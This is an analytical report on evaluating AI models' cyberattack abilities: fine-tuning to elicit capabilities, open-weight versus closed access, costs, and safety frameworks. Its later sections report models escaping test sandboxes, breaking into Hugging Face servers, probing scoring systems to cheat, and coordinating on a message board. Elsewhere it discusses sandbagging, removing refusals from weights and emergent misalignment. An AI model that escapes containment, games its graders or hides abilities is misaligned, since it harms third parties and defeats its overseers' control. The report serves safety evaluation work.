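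For MMLU, much of this training seems to have revealed knowledge that the older models already had. When the researchers stopped listing the answer options and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, the newer models' lead almost vanished, even without this training. The older models apparently had about as much knowledge but were worse at answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers did not run a similar check on GSM8K, where 600,000 worked examples could well have taught the models some mathematics.

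The experiment also helps answer the question from the forum. After the practice, models that had used more computing in their original training still scored higher, and the relationship was closer than before, so the scores still reflected differences between the models. But the practice also allowed much smaller models to do better than guessing on MMLU. Models needed roughly 10^22 computing operations of original training to do this before the practice, and about a twentieth of that after 64,000 practice questions.

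These tests were short, and the result might not carry over to a long cyberattack. But an evaluator could apply the same method to The Last Ones by training both the new model and an older one, already judged harmless, on the same practice networks. If only the new model then passed, the recordings alone could not explain its success. If both passed, either the recordings had taught them the skill or they had it already. The new model would then add little risk beyond that of the older one, and the developer might have more reason to guard the recordings or to reconsider its judgement of the older model.

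### How much information the training adds

The amount of training a model needs is another clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, developed a way to measure it in bits. Just before the model trains on each example, they record how poorly it predicts the right answer. From this they subtract the average error that the finished model makes on new examples, then add up the differences:

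excess description length = Σ (error on example *i* before training on it − finished model's average error on new examples)

Suppose two models both start with an error of 8 bits per example and finish with an error of 1 bit. One reaches 1 bit after a single example, so its total error above the final level is 7 bits. The other improves steadily over 10,000 examples, averaging 3.5 bits above the final level, so its total is about 35,000 bits. The two models could have identical scores before and after training, but the second learned 5,000 times as much information.

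Donoway and colleagues found that teaching a model an underlying skill, such as multiplication, reduced the information it needed to learn a task using that skill by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports that the same measure separated elicitation from teaching in several families of models, on tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a single example was enough to elicit much of a model's best performance. If cyberattacks follow the same pattern, a developer that gives each new model more security training may be reducing the training an attacker needs to add, even if each model scores the same as the last before the attacker trains it.

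A related method limits how many of the model's weights training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could produce up to half the improvement of full fine-tuning, and that training a few thousand to tens of thousands could produce 95% of it. A hundred 32-bit weights can store at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a collection of attack methods, so most of the improvement from training so few weights must come from what the model already knew.

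The number of examples is a poorer guide for long agentic tasks. A hundred trajectories as long as the longest ones in the CTF-Dojo experiment would contain more than three million tokens, which could include many facts the model did not know. Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model may spend its first examples learning the required answer format, which can make early progress look like a gain in ability. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, and they validated it on models with at most 14 billion parameters.

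Whether gains transfer to kinds of task left out of the training is further evidence. Poor transfer, as with the Docker escape, suggests that the training taught particular attacks. Good transfer would point to a broader skill, provided the test tasks do not resemble the training tasks too closely. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked for such resemblance by comparing its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for paraphrases as well as exact copies.

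Heavy training can also make a model worse at other tasks. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that some small models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions gave one-letter or one-word answers to unrelated requests. A model this narrow might pass a short test but still be of little use to an attacker who needs it to adapt.

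### Two models with the same final score

Suppose an evaluator trains two models to attack simulated networks. Both complete the attack in 5% of runs before training and 60% afterwards. Model A needed 100 trajectories and Model B needed 100,000. A report that gave only the scores before and after training would make the two models look equally dangerous. The evaluator could instead test them at several points along the way, with results like these:

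| Training trajectories | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 60% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 60% |

A criminal group that could obtain 1,000 trajectories would get a 60% success rate from Model A and 7% from Model B. A state that could obtain 100,000 would get 60% from either. The evaluator can estimate the risk for whatever number of trajectories the threat model assumes, without first deciding whether the training revealed the skill or taught it. This answers most of the objection, because training on more trajectories than the attacker could obtain no longer affects the result.

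The evaluator has to measure effort by the resources an attacker would need. A count of trajectories leaves out the resources needed to collect each one and to run any RL, so it would be better to plot the score against money and expert hours, with a separate curve for each training method. The evaluator would need to revise the curves if someone published the 100,000 trajectories, since the criminal group could then get them for almost nothing.

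The curve can rise after a flat stretch. Suppose an attack requires ten separate skills, and each practice trajectory demonstrates one of them at random. Covering all ten takes about 29 trajectories on average. A model that had to learn every skill this way might fail every end-to-end run until it had seen the last skill, then improve suddenly. To avoid mistaking this for a lack of progress, the evaluator should also track component tasks and the number of steps completed, and continue training up to the attacker's full budget instead of extrapolating from the early results.

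### Misuse and a model acting on its own

An attacker who can retrain the model can do the same damage whether the retraining reveals an ability or teaches it. But the difference affects what a developer can do about the risk. If any model would pass the test after training on a particular set of recordings, restricting one model will achieve less than keeping the recordings out of circulation.

The difference matters much more if the worry is what a deployed model might do on its own. Nobody will have trained the deployed copy of Model B on 100,000 attack trajectories, so its 60% score is weak evidence of how that copy would behave. The 5% it scored before training is more relevant, and is high enough that 50 independent attempts would give it about a 92% chance of at least one success. A developer should also be more cautious if the model has access to its own weights and to training tools,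 since it might be able to do some of the training itself.

Model A is more worrying in this respect. Because 100 trajectories were enough, the deployed model may already have most of the skill but not show it, either because the format is unfamiliar or because it is sandbagging. To find out, the evaluator needs training that can reveal a skill but can teach very little. Redwood Research notes that fine-tuning can adjust just one layer of a model, or a "soft prompt", a set of trained numbers that the model receives along with its input. If Model A improved almost as much with only a few demonstrations and a few hundred changed weights, it very probably had the skill already. A failure to improve would be less informative, because such light training might not overcome sandbagging.

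Abilities that combine several skills the model already has are the hardest to judge. A deployed model that can perform every step of an attack but rarely combines them might do better with a longer run, a better scaffold or notes from earlier attempts, none of which changes its weights. If brief training on combining the steps improves its performance a lot, the developer should retest the original model with more time and better tools before concluding that it could not carry out the attack by itself.

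## Open-weight and closed models

An attacker could raise Model B's success rate from 5% to 60% only by changing its weights, so the danger depends on who can change them. Anyone with enough money and skill can retrain a model whose weights are public. People who use a model only through a website or programming interface cannot, although some companies sell a service that fine-tunes a closed model on a customer's data. People who steal a closed model's weights, and employees of the company that made it, may also be able to retrain it.

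| Kind of access | Who could retrain the model | Should the evaluator test a fine-tuned version? |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the money, data and skill, for as long as copies exist | Yes |
| Stolen weights | The thief and anyone who receives a copy | Yes, unless theft is very unlikely |
| A company's fine-tuning service | Customers, within the limits the company sets | Yes, by training through the service itself |
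| Ordinary use through an interface | Nobody outside the company | Usually not, except as a safety margin |
| Staff access | Employees who can reach the weights and a training system | Yes, after as much training as an employee could run unnoticed |

### Publishing the weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can do little about problems it discovers later. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could slow that model's spread by no longer offering it, but could not delete existing copies.

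Publishing a model's weights also removes the safeguards that a company builds around it. A company can filter a closed model's inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and ban accounts. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filters, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. Methods of removing refusals from the weights now need little computing power, according to *TamperBench* (2026), which describes a toolkit for testing models after such changes.

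Casper and colleagues report that the best defences against retraining a model have lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them, although designers of these defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasted thousands of steps.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data can be over ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as adding defences afterwards, according to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. But a model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. Casper and colleagues describe a model trained without material on biological threats that answered questions about them after researchers gave it a text containing the answers. It is also unclear whether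 filtering could work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer that relies on any of these defences needs to fine-tune the model and test it to find out how much training the defences withstand.

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model when training methods improve, so it needs a wider safety margin than it would for a closed model. It can also release the model in stages. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company could first offer the model through a fine-tuning service, with few restrictions on the training data, and watch what customers do with it. A careful attacker might wait for the weights, so an uneventful trial would be weak evidence of safety. But if the trial produced a harmful result, the developer could still cancel the release.

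Developers may also have a legal reason to account for retraining in their tests. Wei and colleagues point out that American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have applied the same rules to a model and to versions fine-tuned within a set compute limit.

### Marginal and absolute risk

A developer about to publish a dangerous model may argue that attackers already have one nearly as good. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models already make possible. Absolute risk is the total, including what attackers could do anyway. Suppose the best public model completes The Last Ones in 8% of attempts, and a new one completes it in 10%. Publishing the new model would raise the success rate available to attackers on this test by two percentage points, but the total would be 10%.

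Marginal risk is a sensible basis for deciding on a single release, because withholding the new model would still leave attackers with the 8% model. Casper and colleagues also warn that keeping some models closed could hold back open science or concentrate power. They say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

The difficulty is that many developers can make the same argument one after another. Wallace and colleagues warned of this when they assessed gpt-oss, and the formula for long tasks shows how serious the problem could become. Suppose each of five releases gets single steps right slightly more often than the last, and a run fails after any error:

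| Release | Success on each step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 3% |
| Second | 92% | 7% |
| Third | 94% | 14% |
| Fourth | 96% | 27% |
| Fifth | 98% | 52% |

Each developer could truthfully report a gain of two points on component tasks, which a small test might not detect. But the fifth model completes about half of its attacks, while the first almost always fails.

Real releases have been less regular but have moved in the same direction. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was "only a modest improvement" on the earlier DeepSeek V3.1. In July 2026, Kimi K3 got an average of six steps further through The Last Ones than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier. Its developer, Moonshot, then published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. The next developer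 can now compare its model with Kimi K3, although a comparison with the models available a year earlier would show a large jump.

To prevent this, developers could also compare each new model with what was public on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. They could agree on an absolute level of dangerous ability at which they would stop publishing weights, whatever their competitors had released. One company acting alone would achieve little if others kept publishing, so such a limit would probably have to come from governments or an agreement among developers.

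The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model also depends on how much both it and older open models improve with training. Suppose a new model scores 10% on a test and an older one scores 8%. If only the new model reaches 60% after the same fine-tuning on related tasks, its release adds far more than two points. An evaluator therefore has to fine-tune the older model too, which OpenAI did not have the capacity to do for gpt-oss's competitors.

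The attacker may also get help from a stronger model or outside knowledge. Wei and colleagues ruled out both for their imagined attacker, because such help makes it harder to say how much of the risk comes from the model itself. Their rule helps with assigning responsibility, but a real attacker has no reason to follow it. An estimate of absolute risk should include whatever recordings and advice the attacker could obtain.

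### Closed models

People who use a closed model through an interface can write prompts, build scaffolds and try many times, but they cannot retrain it. A helpful-only model in the best available scaffold gives the evaluator the same options, without the refusals that users would face. Opponents of fine-tuning can add that it takes time away from work on scaffolds, which real users will certainly build. A high score after heavy fine-tuning might lead a company to restrict a model because of an ability that none of its users could elicit.

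For ordinary use, this argument is largely right if the evaluator has ruled out sandbagging. But users can still collect a closed model's answers and train an open-weight model on them, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did with chemistry. To measure that risk, the evaluator would need to train an open-weight model on the answers and test it, rather than fine-tune the closed model.

The argument fails if outsiders obtain the weights. A group able to steal weights from a leading company would probably have more skill and money than most people who download a public model, so the evaluator should assume the group would train the model for longer and with more money.

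The probability of theft still matters. If a developer puts it at 2% over the model's life, the expected harm from someone retraining the model is about a fiftieth of what it would be if the developer published the weights, other things being equal. That might justify a smaller experiment, but it would hardly justify skipping the experiment for a model that could cause severe harm. The result would mainly help the developer decide how strongly to protect the weights, since filters on customers' requests would not stop a thief.

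Employees may not need to steal anything. They may have access to the company's training system, its security data and colleagues' advice, which could make them better equipped than any outsider. Their main obstacle is that someone may notice a large training run. An evaluator could find out how much training one or two employees could do with their normal permissions, then test the model after that amount of training.

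In early 2025, customers could fine-tune some closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to *Illusory Safety* (2025). Providers may filter customers' training data and test the fine-tuned model. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that these checks can fail because the data may look harmless and the fine-tuned model may behave well until a particular trigger appears.

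Evaluators can best test a fine-tuning service by sending the practice data through it with its checks switched on. If the service restricts the training, as OpenAI's did when METR used it, a score from unrestricted training would overstate the abilities customers could give the model. If the company offers the service only for an older model, evaluators should fine-tune that model.

The company may also retrain the model itself. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* mentions one apparent example, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber. In the discussion of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, one participant said that companies sometimes have specialised versions internally and do not seem to test them. Testing such a version directly once it is built would be more accurate, but fine-tuning the general model first would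 give warning before employees or selected customers could use the specialised one.

Fine-tuning might be useful even if nobody retrains the model. ARC Evals argues that it is hard to set an upper limit on what many people might achieve with clever prompts and tools. If a model still fails after training on related tasks, a better prompt seems less likely to make it succeed, so the fine-tuned score could serve as a safety margin. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that attacks that alter a model's internals can predict and conservatively estimate how well unfamiliar prompt-based attacks will work.

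That experiment used models of about 8 billion parameters and tested biology questions and compliance with harmful requests, so it may be weak evidence about a 32-step attack. Better prompts can also raise scores more than training does, as Wei and colleagues found, so a fine-tuned model with a plain prompt might score lower than the original model with a good one. The evaluator should give the fine-tuned model the best available prompts and scaffold before treating its score as a margin.

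### Chinese open-weight models

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of that use is hard to track. It lists customization, low cost and strong performance among the reasons for their popularity. Because companies can adapt these models, a test of the model as released leaves out much of what adapted versions can do.

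The developers have published little about how retraining could change what their models can do. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, each from a different developer, and found that only OpenAI had reported testing its model under malicious fine-tuning. The reports on Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 did not mention any such test, and neither did those on Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, so the omission was not limited to Chinese developers. Some developers may have run tests without reporting them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had published coding scores for GLM-5.2 by July 2026 but no results on cybersecurity benchmarks or safeguards.

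Government bodies have tested the models more thoroughly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and judged it about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. It tested the American models with the companies' outside safeguards switched off but left every model's built-in refusals in place.

Those refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's hacking scores, so training the model to comply would add little in cybersecurity. The model refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused in ten long tasks that involved writing attacks on software. It also refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

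GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but CAISI measured only how often and in how much detail the models answered, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI tested the safeguards only with prompts, so it describes those results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

None of these results shows how much fine-tuning on related tasks would raise scores. In CAISI's mathematics tests, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, so even slight preparation can matter. AISI did no elicitation specific to GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, although its guide to open-weight risks calls worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. In 2026 AISI aimed to measure how far open models trailed closed ones, and its tests are better suited to that than to deciding whether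 to publish weights.

The tests of Kimi K3 show which conclusions hold despite this omission. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from its one complete run of The Last Ones that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gives it initial access. No later training result could overturn that conclusion. In a separate test with 41 known weaknesses in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20. It scored 32.2% overall on such attacks, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

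Retraining might change this second result. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at these attacks because of distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. If its developer had few examples of successful attacks to train on, someone with better examples might improve it considerably. This explanation is unproven, and Kimi K3 may instead lack a more general skill that would take much more training to acquire.

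Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones have the same limitation. AISI put the gap in cybersecurity at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Irregular found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model. Another company, Vals, found a smaller gap in tests of network hacking, where a DeepSeek model came close to Daybreak, a cybersecurity model that OpenAI offers only to a limited group, according to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом*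 (2026).

AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Attackers can retrain the open models as soon as the weights are released, so defenders may have less time than these estimates suggest. The difference depends on how much retraining improves the model. The gain was large for the small Qwen3 model that Normann and colleagues trained but slight for gpt-oss.

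AISI and CAISI could measure this directly for the leading Chinese models, because they don't need a developer's permission to retrain public weights. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its simulated networks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 1,000 practice attempts would cost about $46,000 or $1,190, not including the cost of training. The two bodies could retrain one leading open model every few months and publish its scores before and after. Defenders could use the difference to estimate roughly how much to add to the scores of similar models that nobody had retrained.

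## What it costs and what hazards it creates

An evaluator needs computing power for the practice attempts, practice material, people to run the training, time before the release and a secure place to work. The evaluator has to pay for much of this again with each new model.

### Computing

OpenAI publishes a price for its reinforcement fine-tuning service, in which the customer supplies the tasks and a way of scoring the answers, and OpenAI trains the model. The *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a rate of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, so a four-hour run costs $400. If another OpenAI model scores the answers, the customer also pays for that model's tokens. By April 2026, Microsoft was selling reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini through its own cloud and had added a cheaper option (Microsoft, 2026).

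A few hours of training might be enough for short tasks, but long attacks use far more tokens. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for input GPT-6 Astra has recently processed, $10 for new input and $50 for output. A practice run that used all 100 million tokens AISI allowed on its simulated networks would cost at least $100, and 1,000 such runs would cost at least $100,000. A developer training its own model would pay less than these list prices, but an outsider would pay them in full, if it could train the model at all.

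The cost depends heavily on the model and how ambitious the project is. Normann and colleagues spent about $121 on a small model, whereas OpenAI assumed that an attacker might spend millions of dollars on gpt-oss. The cost of training a model of a given ability tends to fall over time, but evaluators' costs may not, because they usually need to test the newest model on longer tasks.

### People, data and time

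Expert-made recordings can easily cost more than computing. Recording 100 expert attacks on practice networks the size of The Last Ones, at 20 hours each, would take 2,000 hours of expert time, or $300,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. Recordings from a stronger model are much cheaper, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to record, and may have to pay experts to demonstrate the steps its model cannot yet do.

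Some engineering work is becoming cheaper because models can do it. The language model that set up the CTF-Dojo challenges may have saved one expert about 16 weeks of work. People still have to check that the practice networks work, that the model cannot exploit flaws in the scoring program and that the training data contains no test material. If the imagined team of ten specialists earned $200,000 a year each, their wages for three months would total $500,000.

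An evaluator may have to train a model, examine its failures and change the practice material several times. Each round depends on the last, so more money does not necessarily shorten the work. A developer can save time by starting with an unfinished version of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but the result may understate what the finished version can do.

The work also has to be repeated for each new model. OpenAI's framework tracks three categories of risk, so a developer that released four models a year would need 12 training projects to cover every category each time. It could reuse practice networks and many recordings, but would need new training runs and final tests. The practice networks also become outdated, as Zero Energy did once the two Astra models could solve it reliably.

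### Why outside evaluators often cannot do it

Outside evaluators usually cannot train a leading closed model, whatever their budget. OpenAI's price list offers fine-tuning only for o4-mini, not for any GPT-6 model. In a May 2026 update to *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform, which new users can no longer join.

Existing customers would still have to pass OpenAI's safety checks on their data and on the finished model. These checks should block a collection of recorded cyberattacks, so an evaluator would need special permission to use one.

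Developers make exceptions for trusted testers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cybersecurity tests use reduced safeguards to measure a model's underlying ability. But testers who can use a model without its safeguards may still have no access to its weights.

As a compromise, a developer could run the evaluator's training on its own computers. The evaluator would choose the practice data and test the result through an interface, without receiving the weights. This would still take the developer's engineers time, and the evaluator would have to trust them to train the model properly. Without such an arrangement, outside researchers can study fine-tuning mostly on open-weight models and older closed ones. That is one reason there is so little public evidence of how much the strongest models would gain from it.

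### Theft and publication

A model trained for a dangerous capability evaluation is more useful to a thief than the original model because it no longer refuses requests and the evaluator has already trained it. A criminal group that could train Model B only to a 7% success rate could get a 60% success rate immediately by stealing the evaluator's finished version. Stealing the 100,000 recordings would be nearly as bad if the group could afford the training run, and the recordings might also improve other models.

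Publishing the method carries a similar but smaller risk. Readers need to know the data, training method and budget to judge whether a low score is meaningful, but the same details help an attacker avoid failed experiments. An evaluator can publish the budget and scores while withholding the recordings and the most useful settings. Trusted outsiders could inspect the withheld material in private, although the public would have to rely on their judgement, as it did with METR's review of gpt-oss.

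### Models that left the test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models with some of its product safeguards switched off. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they reached the internet through a service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they then searched for solutions to their tasks and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers.

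OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The company detected the later activity on 19 July, eight days after the first intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems.

The investigation found conditions that evaluators often create on purpose. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents most responsible had used a very large amount of reasoning and rarely gave up. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat by probing the test system had become more common during an earlier training run, which reinforced this behaviour and contributed to the main model.

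Two outside testers had smaller incidents. AISI gave models internet access to download tools as a human attacker would, but didn't explicitly tell them how they could use it. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet, although the attack did not work. At Irregular, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site, as OpenAI reported in August.

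### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now requires its strictest isolation for work with Astra and for all cybersecurity work. It also monitors all RL and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though the figure varies widely between tasks. At that rate, monitoring $100,000 of practice attempts would cost about $20,000.

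These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model working on an information-search task reached a public chatbot through the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), this was the first such incident OpenAI had disclosed since announcing the new controls. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

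OpenAI paused training again and resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI also says in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it used its strongest models to attack the new offline environments and look for ways out.

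None of these accounts describes a model that evaluators had trained in attack skills for a dangerous capability evaluation. The claim that such a model would be harder to contain is an inference, though a fairly strong one for leading models. Evaluators would remove the model's safeguards, reward it for breaking into computers and give it tasks it could not yet solve. This training would recreate several conditions behind the July incident and give the model practice in the skills it would need to escape. The inference is much weaker for a model like gpt-oss, which could not get through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints even after training.

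Such a project would probably also face more internal requirements than it would have a year earlier. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release it. Training a model for a test could bring it to that level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. If OpenAI applied this to training for evaluations, the evaluator would have to show that the training was safe before finding out how dangerous the trained model was.

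### Side effects on the model's conduct

Training on a narrow unsafe task can change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In some answers, the fine-tuned model proposed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers published the finding in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported rates as high as 50% in some cases.

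The purpose of the code seems to matter. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the same effect, notes that it did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. A recording of a legitimate security exercise may therefore do less harm than the examples in the original experiment, where the assistant gave an unsuspecting user bad code. Evaluators could label their practice tasks as authorised exercises with almost no effort, but they would still need to test the trained model's general conduct.

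Fine-tuning on data that looks harmless can still have side effects. In *SoK* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on comments written in everyday language. The models still wrote working code, but it contained more security weaknesses, and toxic comments made the problem worse.

RL on hacking tasks could also teach a model to cheat, as the training behind the July incident shows. If the scoring program rewards any route to the flag, a model that attacks the test system may score as well as one that solves the task. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An evaluator could use similar graders, but would have to check that they did not also teach the model to give up on hard but solvable tasks.

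These changes do less damage if the evaluator trains a separate copy of the model and uses it only for testing. They could spread if a developer later used that copy to generate training data for another model, or trained it further and released it as a product.

### Cheaper or safer ways to do it

Training in isolation is the most direct way to reduce the danger of escape, but it makes the test less realistic. A real attacker can download tools and look up recent vulnerabilities. An evaluator can replace internet access with stored copies of websites and software, but the model may then fail because something it needs is missing. OpenAI's biology training for gpt-oss would have been particularly hard to reproduce offline, since web browsing accounted for much of the gain. The September escape also shows that an evaluator cannot assume the isolation will hold.

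Clear limits on the task may help with little downside. When OpenAI retested models on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack OpenAI's infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Evaluators could remove a model's refusals but keep instructions about which systems it may attack. They would need to make sure these instructions did not lower the model's score by making it too cautious on the practice network.

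Evaluators can delete the trained weights after testing so that nobody can steal them. To check a disputed result or try a better scaffold six months later, they would then have to pay for the training again. Keeping an encrypted copy offline would avoid this, but someone could still steal the copy. Deletion also does little good if the recordings and training programs remain on an ordinary company server.

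Training on harmless stand-in tasks avoids teaching a model the most dangerous material. An evaluator might train it to plan a long chemistry procedure with safe substances, or to manage a large software project instead of a cyberattack. But this practice may not transfer to the dangerous tasks, just as general programming practice did not bring back Oak's hidden security skills. A poor score after stand-in training would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than one after practice on realistic networks.

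A developer could save more money by fine-tuning only models that already score near a danger threshold. It could skip models far below the threshold and those already past it, since fine-tuning would not change the decision. This is safe only if the range that counts as "near" is wide enough. Model A and Model B had the same score before training, so that score alone could not have shown which one would become dangerous after a little training. Developers could set the range using the gains seen in earlier models, and occasionally fine-tune a model well below that range to check that those gains had not grown.

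Several evaluators could also share one trained model through a secure interface. This would divide the cost, avoid making several dangerous copies, and let small organisations test a model they could not have trained themselves. But if the training missed an ability, every evaluator would miss it too, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. An outside evaluator might also suspect the developer of deliberately training the shared model badly to get a low score. Letting an independent team choose the practice data and occasionally paying for a second version trained by different people would reduce both problems, but would use up some of the savings.

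## What safety frameworks ask for and what evaluators report doing

A safety framework is a developer's published policy, which the developer can change, for finding dangerous abilities and deciding what to do about them. In December 2023, OpenAI promised in its framework to fine-tune models for each kind of misuse before testing them. It narrowed that promise in April 2025 and reported no such training when it released its strongest closed model in September 2026.

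### OpenAI's promise in 2023

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI would test each model with and without its safeguards. The tests without safeguards had to cover the worst case OpenAI knew of in each field. Testers would use base models with carefully chosen prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" (route to harm).

This is closest to the fourth of the five levels of preparation described earlier, training on related tasks. OpenAI did not say how long it would train these versions, what data it would use or how far the practice tasks would differ from the test, so a small experiment could have satisfied the wording.

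The promise did not depend on who would have access to the model. OpenAI used the results from tests without safeguards to decide how well to protect the model's weights. If a model scored "high" or above in any field, the company would strengthen its security to prevent anyone from bypassing the safeguards by stealing the model. Testing a fine-tuned version makes sense for this purpose even if customers can't retrain the model, because someone who stole the weights could retrain it.

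OpenAI said it would repeat the tests during training, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. A model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor is a little over three doublings ahead. Testing it at each doubling in all four of the framework's risk categories would have required 12 fine-tuned versions before training finished.

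### The narrower promise of 2025

OpenAI replaced this text in April 2025. Under the new version, testers try to approximate what the adversary in the threat model could get out of the model, using the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. OpenAI adds that testers should adjust these measures to the access it expects people to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

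For a closed model, this means the second level (refusals removed) plus good scaffolding. For an open-weight model, it also calls for fine-tuning, but OpenAI does not specify what kind. Training a model to use a command line would arguably satisfy the wording, although OpenAI went much further with gpt-oss a few months later.

Releasing the weights is only an example, so the same reasoning should apply to a fine-tuning service. OpenAI also lists enabling fine-tuning in the framework among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date. Adjusting the test to the expected access would mean including a fine-tuned model in the new assessment, though OpenAI does not say so outright.

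This rule fits theft less well, because a company does not normally expect its weights to be stolen. The 2025 wording therefore suits tests of what customers could do, but it no longer clearly covers tests of how dangerous a stolen model could become. OpenAI still requires strong security for models that reach its High level, but it may judge whether a model has reached that level by a lower score than a thief could get from the same model.

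Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's 2023 framework, so the company's promise to test fine-tuned versions applied to it. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would handle those risks through its terms of service and by monitoring use (Fortune, 2025).

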